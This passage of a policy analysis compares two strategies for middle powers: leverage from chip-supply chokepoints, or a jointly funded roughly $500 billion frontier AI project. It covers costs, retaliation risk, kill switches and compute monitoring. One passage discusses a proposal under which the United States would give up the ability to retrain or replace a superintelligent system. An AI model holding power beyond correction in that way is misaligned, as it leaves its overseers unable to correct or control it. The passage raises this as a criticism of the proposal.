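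An embargo on new equipment would also leave existing computers running. In the earlier example of an embargo on ASML's machines, chip output was 22% lower after two years than it would otherwise have been. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, developers would need only a ninth as much computing after two years to reach the same capability. Export controls could slow AI development, but stopping it would also require limits on how developers use the chips they already have.

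#### The risk of war

Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that diplomacy and trade restrictions might work early on but fail later, because a government that believed ASI was close could accept enormous losses for a chance at total victory. If even complete isolation failed, the coalition would have to choose between giving up and using force.

That choice would be extremely dangerous because the United States and China have nuclear weapons, and either might treat an attack on its data centres as the start of a war. Their earlier paper warns that a country losing the race might attack the leader's research programme. The self-defence clause would give middle powers a legal argument for a similar attack. Threatening one might deter dangerous research, but only if the leaders believed the threat, and carrying it out could be catastrophic.

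Other proposals face the same problem. *Article XII*, from the draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, begins with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, then allows cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. It requires countries to limit harm to civilians and forbids using the strikes as an excuse for conquest. Those rules might limit a conflict, but they would not make the target country more likely to accept an attack.

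*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the two AI leaders, the United States and China, that would limit dangerous research and the scale of training. Both leaders would have to want an agreement, which is a big assumption, but middle powers would not have to win a trade war against them first.

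In that arrangement, chokepoints could help governments verify compliance. Barnett argues that tracking new AI chips is feasible because so few factories and suppliers produce them, and warns that it would become much harder if production spread. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could report where chipmaking machines, processors and memory went. An embargo that drove the United States and China to build separate supply chains could destroy that advantage before the two countries had agreed to anything.

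## Leverage compared with building a frontier model

Leverage works only if the other side weighs what it could lose before it acts. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, some Europeans doubted that Washington would do this. Anton Leicht had advised middle powers in 2025 not to join the race to build models, but after the order he worked out what joining would cost.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) assumes that the best AI systems become so valuable that even a short lead brings a decisive economic and military advantage. Leicht also assumes that the American government acts on immediate domestic concerns, so mutual dependence does not restrain it. If both assumptions hold, a country either owns a frontier model or is at the mercy of whoever does. Controlling a chokepoint would not protect a country without a model, because American officials would ignore its threats.

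Leicht still prefers bargaining and thinks both assumptions could turn out wrong. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he points out that a European manufacturer loses little by learning of a new material a few months after an American rival if its product takes two years to reach the market anyway. A short lead would matter much more if AI also sped up factories and experiments, because each improvement would help produce the next. *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), a report from the Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the opposite conclusion to *The Moonshot*, arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, at adapting imported AI to their economies and governments.

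The evidence for the second assumption is mixed. American officials seem not to have considered allies when they drafted the June order, but no ally had threatened anything. Washington did respond to its dependence on foreign suppliers when it suspended the Affiliates Rule during the rare-earth dispute and exempted chips for American data centres from tariffs.

### Leicht's $500 billion project

Leicht would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would join yet. Members would irrevocably commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure at the start, so that they would gain less by leaving.

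The money would fund a single company organised like an American AI developer. Each government would appoint a senior official, whom Leicht calls a "project czar", to deal with the company and keep ministries from interfering in its research.

| Item | Leicht's estimate over four years |
|---|---|
| Three million AI chips in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep public support, such as energy subsidies and money for host regions | $80 billion |
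| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies and teams | $25 billion |
| Rented computing and public supercomputers until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power plants and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

The chips would be from Nvidia's Blackwell generation and would need 5–6 gigawatts of power. Most people who quote low costs for Chinese models count only the final training run. Leicht also counts the experiments before it, the training after it, and the computing used by AI agents that write the developer's code. Unlike an American company, the project would not at first need computing to serve millions of customers.

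Spread over four years, the total is about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what Brookings expects five American companies to invest in 2026. It is therefore a conceivable sum for a group of rich countries. Leicht offers the figures only as a guide to the order of magnitude, and some are rough. For example, he budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at $5–8 million a year each, they would cost $3–5 billion over four years. Correcting this would barely change the total.

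If things went well, the company might release a frontier model about two years after its launch. Leicht thinks the model would help for only about three months unless members kept paying for the next one. Members might also have to steer their own businesses towards the company's models, because American companies are much better at selling software.

Leicht doubts any of this will happen. Finance ministries would have to borrow enormous sums for a technical gamble with no clear customers, and the project would be exposed to American pressure throughout. He would support it if governments became willing to pay and the United States blocked the alternatives, for instance by refusing to allow chip exports to data centres in allied countries.

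### The Oxford blueprint

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, are more hopeful. The 29 contributors to this memo, published by an AI governance group at Oxford, include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They compare four ways for a middle power to get advanced AI:

| Strategy | Main problem or advantage, according to the blueprint |
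|---|---|
| Import closed models | Cheap at first, but the supplier can cut off access |
| Use models that anyone can download | Cheap, but behind the frontier and still partly dependent on foreigners |
| Support a national company | Expensive for one country, and likely to stay behind |
| Build a model jointly | Shares the cost and gives members guaranteed access |

The case for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, so ten countries can share an expense that each would otherwise pay in full. The cost of answering users' questions, by contrast, rises with the number of users, so a small country pays little for it.

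Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion. These figures are lower than Leicht's because they cover only one run and one cluster. A developer may need several of each, as well as experiments between runs. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster. That is $15 billion a year, nearly three-quarters of the projected purchase price of the leading cluster in 2028.

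The blueprint also relies on recruiting talent. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But the 87 include people who left for California long ago and may not want to return. Leicht's staff budget, which includes $10 billion just to replace the shares that recruits would give up, is probably a better guide to the cost of bringing them home.

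The two plans also differ on the value of partial success. Abecassis and colleagues think that even a project that fell short would leave its members with better researchers, data and infrastructure, and they hope that new methods could make up for having fewer chips. Leicht thinks this is unlikely, because a company with far more computing power would probably find those methods first. He also thinks a model a few months behind the frontier would give no protection if the United States kept its best systems to itself, and that importing those systems would be cheaper than building one if they stayed on sale.

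Leicht's argument is too strict for the situations in between. A hospital that loses access to an American model for three weeks would benefit from a weaker one that still works. But the argument is a good one against paying for a weaker model and expecting it to provide military or economic parity.

### What Europe has funded so far

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) ("Europe launches EFAI"), the initiative will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) ("Artificial intelligence") reports private commitments of €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier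 research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and says the laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

A billion euros is about 0.2% of Leicht's budget. EFAI may produce good research, but nobody should expect it to build models that match the leading American ones with that money.

The EU's plans for computing are larger. McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, reports that the Commission is offering €10 billion for seven data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, and hopes to attract another €20 billion from investors. The minimum total of 700,000 chips is less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. At his price per chip, €30 billion would pay for about half of those 700,000. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, adds that only about €1 billion was committed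 in July, and that the chips would still be American.

Under the Oxford blueprint, five such sites were to be delivering chips by 2027. The EU did not open bidding until July 2026, so this part of the plan is already late.

### The two strategies side by side

The comparison below assumes that a country already holds a chokepoint. Creating one could take as long as building a frontier model and be no more certain to succeed.

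| | Using an existing chokepoint | Building a frontier model jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little to hold it, but possibly ruinous losses from an embargo | About $500 billion over four years |
| Time to effect | Weeks or months for memory and maintenance, about a year for new EUV machines | About two years if all goes well |
| Exposure to retaliation | Greatest during a dispute, and a country can still back down | Lasts for years, because the project keeps needing American chips |
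| Durability | Until the leader finds a substitute | As long as members keep paying to stay at the frontier |
| Keeping access to AI | Plausible, because the demand is modest | Strong, but only if the project succeeds |
| Shaping how companies build AI | Possible for cheap demands, but untested | Full control of the members' own model and little over anyone else's |
| Slowing or stopping AI development | Very hard, and probably beyond any single country | Likely to make it harder by adding another competitor |

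One possible exception to the last row is that members could offer to stop their own project if the United States and China also accepted limits. The offer would give members leverage only if the leaders took the project seriously, and by then the project would already have added to the race.

Leverage is clearly cheaper than building a frontier model, so Ward-Jackson would try it first. Ward-Jackson adds in *The Future's Not Set* that AI might split into specialised models and hardware, which would make a huge investment in one general model a mistake.

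In the interview, Leicht also expects every six months of delay to add at least $100 billion to the project's cost, as chips get harder to buy and American developers pull further ahead. On that estimate, the cost had reached about $600 billion by December 2026.

Suppose a coalition could build now for $500 billion or spend a year trying leverage, after which building would cost $700 billion. If leverage has a chance *q* of working, trying it first is cheaper on average when

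700 × (1 − *q*) < 500, or *q* > 29%.

If the attempt to use leverage took two years, building a frontier model afterwards would cost $900 billion, and the attempt would need more than a 44% chance of success to be worthwhile. The true thresholds are higher, because this calculation leaves out the cost of the dispute and treats promised access as equal to ownership. But if governments would never pay to build the model, as Leicht expects, they lose nothing by waiting.

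Building a frontier model may also take too long. *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (Euronews, 2026) reports the timetable of the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, who presented his strategy on 30 November. A two-year project started the next day would miss that deadline by six to twelve months.

### The coercion shield

A coalition that built its own model would still depend on the United States for chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note that their plan assumes continued access to hardware sold largely by American companies. Leicht treats this dependence as the hardest part of the project. Washington could block chip exports to the project with powers it already has, and would have more reason to do so as the project neared success.

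Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield". If the United States stopped selling chips to the project, members would restrict the supplies that American AI depends on, such as EUV machines and, if East Asian countries joined, memory. He thinks this is more promising than the usual proposals to use ASML as leverage, because all the members would have agreed to it and because it would threaten Nvidia as well as the US government. Nvidia needs those supplies, has influence in Washington and would like more customers anyway, so it might argue the project's case. The demand is also modest, because the United States would only have to keep selling chips, without changing anything at home.

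The shield is meant to deter new restrictions, which is generally easier than extracting a concession. It would also have to work only until the chips were in European and Canadian data centres, because the United States could not easily take them back after that.

The timing is unfavourable to the coalition, however, because an American ban would stop deliveries to the project at once, whereas an embargo on new EUV machines would take about a year to reduce chip production. Withholding high-bandwidth memory would hurt much sooner, but the coalition's most likely first members do not control it. Stopping maintenance of ASML's machines would also be faster, but it would disrupt the factories in Taiwan that make the project's own chips.

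The case for building also contradicts itself. Leicht says a country needs its own model because economic incentives do not restrain this American government, but the shield works only if they do. If Washington would ignore a threat to its chip supply when deciding who may use Fable 5, it might also ignore that threat when deciding who may buy Nvidia's chips.

Leicht's partial reply is that Nvidia has more influence with the government than Anthropic does, and that officials might let the sales continue because they expected the project to fail. That could get the project through its first year or two. But the protection would weaken as the model improved, and the next generation of chips would need the same permission.

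Leicht calls the shield a highly risky bet. It also uses up leverage, because a coalition that threatens to withhold machines to protect its chip purchases cannot easily make the same threat to obtain safety tests or slower development.

The project would also need American AI agents to help write its code until it had its own. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. Leicht hopes another company would sell access for a high price, perhaps because it did not see the Europeans as a serious threat.

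### How a second model changes the bargaining

A country with its own model might also bargain harder. Abecassis and colleagues describe jointly built models as "valuable cards" in future negotiations and argue that members would gain more say over international rules.

The benefit depends on what the country is bargaining for. In the earlier invented example of deterrence, the middle power lost 150 from a cut-off, so it was willing to lose 140 on an embargo to reverse it. If a weaker model of its own reduced the loss from 150 to 50, the country would be much safer, but it would no longer accept a loss of 140 to regain access, and the leader would know this. Owning a fallback therefore makes a country less dependent on access, but can also make its threat to fight for access less believable.

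A fallback model is more useful when a country wants to change what a foreign developer does. Suppose the EU orders an American developer to delay a dangerous model, and the US government threatens to withdraw every American model in response. If European hospitals and public offices can run on a non-American model for a few months, the Commission has less reason to give way.

This leverage does not require a frontier model. Leicht accepts that models a few months behind the frontier weaken American developers' bargaining position a little, and he would encourage building them if the price were reasonable. Brookings wants middle powers to keep enough capacity and bargaining power to avoid subordination, without trying to match the leaders in every area. It sees the best opening in factories and robots, where American suppliers are less dominant, though China is already strong there.

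Middle powers could combine a cheaper model as a fallback with a chokepoint as a deterrent reasonably well. EFAI could contribute to the fallback without coming close to the frontier. It would be harder to combine the $500 billion project with a campaign to win concessions, because both need the same threats.

### Will advanced AI help the leaders replace their suppliers?

AI might speed up the leaders' search for substitutes. Abecassis and colleagues expect systems at or above human level to bring rapid innovation in the rest of the technology needed for AI. They mention this as a benefit for middle powers, but American companies with better models could also use those models to design lithography machines and chemicals.

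Forethought, a research organisation studying the transition to advanced AI, warns that middle powers will have less leverage the longer they wait, because the United States will be further ahead economically and militarily. It advises them to use their leverage early and not to try to build their own frontier model. In his summary of the interview, Reed adds that the United States would have an incentive to rebuild its own industry and cut its allies out.

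A country can replace foreign suppliers without inventing anything. Leicht worries that American investors who expect AI to transform manufacturing will buy specialised foreign companies before their owners realise what they are worth. He also expects the United States to rebuild factories at home if foreign ones are hard to combine with AI. He wants governments to screen such purchases and help manufacturers install the sensors and flexible production lines that AI systems could use.

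Chipmaking will probably change slowly. Barnett notes that new semiconductor manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. An AI system could suggest a better mirror in an afternoon, but someone would still have to make it, test it for months and get it working with thousands of other parts. Much of what ASML's engineers know comes from practice and isn't written down, so a model couldn't learn it from documents. The suppliers could also use AI to improve their own machines, as long as they kept access to good models.

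Demand for memory and EUV machines is outrunning supply, which makes the current suppliers more important. Losing either input now would hurt the United States more than it would have a few years ago.

Another invented example shows how these trends could combine. The yearly value of what an embargo would stop grows by 50% a year, while the time needed to replace the supplier falls from ten years to none. The total loss from an embargo is the yearly value multiplied by the years needed to replace the supplier. The last two columns show the probability of an embargo above which the leader should yield. The leader always loses 100 by restoring access to a model. It loses 300 at first by delaying AI development, and this loss also grows by 50% a year because AI is becoming more valuable.

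| Year | Yearly loss | Years to replace the supplier | Total loss | Threshold for restoring access | Threshold for delaying development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 150 | 8 | 1,200 | 8% | 38% |
| 2 | 225 | 6 | 1,350 | 7% | 50% |
| 3 | 338 | 4 | 1,350 | 7% | 75% |
| 4 | 506 | 2 | 1,013 | 10% | No chance is high enough |
| 5 | 759 | 0 | 0 | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

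The supplier's power to do damage grows for two years, levels off and then collapses. A government that wants access could wait until year 3 and be no worse off, but one that wants a delay faces a harder task with every year it waits, even while its companies earn record profits. If replacement took twenty years, the decline would be slower, but waiting would still affect the two demands differently.

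Middle powers also give up some leverage with each sale, because they can withhold future chips and machines but not those already in American data centres and factories. An AI leader that expects a dispute in 2030 has good reason to buy all it can before then.

### Can supply threats change how companies train and test AI?

Withholding chipmaking machines or memory affects how much computing power a company has, but does not determine how the company uses it. A developer with fewer chips could train a smaller model, serve fewer customers or spend less on safety tests, and the Dutch or South Korean government would have little idea which the developer had chosen.

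To influence training, middle powers would have to attach conditions to supply and check that companies met them. Barnett writes that steering AI development, for example by making companies use certain safety techniques, requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it. Governments would have to know where the chips were and be able to monitor large training runs. New chips could carry tamper-resistant devices that report their location. Taiwan and South Korea could help with this, but the US government would probably have to agree to inspections in the United States.

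Such conditions would need to apply before a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but a company can then run it on a few. Barnett adds that nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. An embargo imposed after training could slow the next model while leaving the current one in use.

Forethought proposes that middle powers make demands about the design of AI itself. They would first ask to see the documents that set out how powerful models used by the American government should behave. They would also argue that military systems should obey international law. Eventually they would insist that any superintelligent system refuse to help one country crush another.

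Transparency about these documents might be a realistic request, since the United States would lose fairly little by agreeing. The final demand is much less plausible. Forethought itself points out that the United States would have to give up the ability to retrain or replace the system, which would amount to handing an AI permanent political and military power. Other countries would also struggle to verify that the United States had given up that ability.

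### Could threats make AI development less safe?

A threat to supply could push an AI leader to take more risks. If American officials expected to lose access to new machines, they might stockpile chips and urge companies to get as far as possible before the shortage began. Barnett similarly warns that governments expecting a ban on advanced AI might build up unmonitored computing capacity beforehand.

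Forethought and Leicht both discuss middle powers threatening to offer chipmaking equipment to China if the United States refuses them access. This might frighten Washington more than an embargo would, but it is also more dangerous. Carrying out the threat could give China the means to train more powerful models without any agreement on how to do so safely. Barnett, by contrast, wants governments to keep chip production concentrated and to send such equipment only to places likely to accept later inspections.

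Forethought goes further and suggests "kill switches", arrangements that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington broke a promise of access. These are meant to keep the promise reliable even after the United States has become too strong to need its allies. But a false alarm or a contract dispute might then lead to an attack on a nuclear power, which is a very large risk to take to enforce a supply agreement.

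A slower supply of chips could also improve safety by giving researchers more time to study existing models and governments more time to write rules. This benefit is most likely if the restriction is predictable and applies to both the United States and China, so that neither expects the other to use the delay to get ahead. An embargo against one of them over access to a commercial model would meet neither condition.

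Building another frontier model also carries risks. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a project committed to responsible development would attract researchers and encourage rivals to raise their standards. But Leicht's version would have to copy existing developers' methods as fast as possible, under political pressure to show results. Barnett expects restraint to become harder as more countries develop advanced AI, because each one would have to agree to it.

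Releasing the resulting model for anyone to download would add to the danger. Leicht estimates that if the model stayed four months behind the leaders, defenders would have four months to prepare for each new capability before terrorists and hostile states could use it too. A middle power that wanted safer AI would probably do more good by asking developers to accept outside testing in exchange for reliable supplies. This demand places little burden on the developer and gives nobody a reason to rush.
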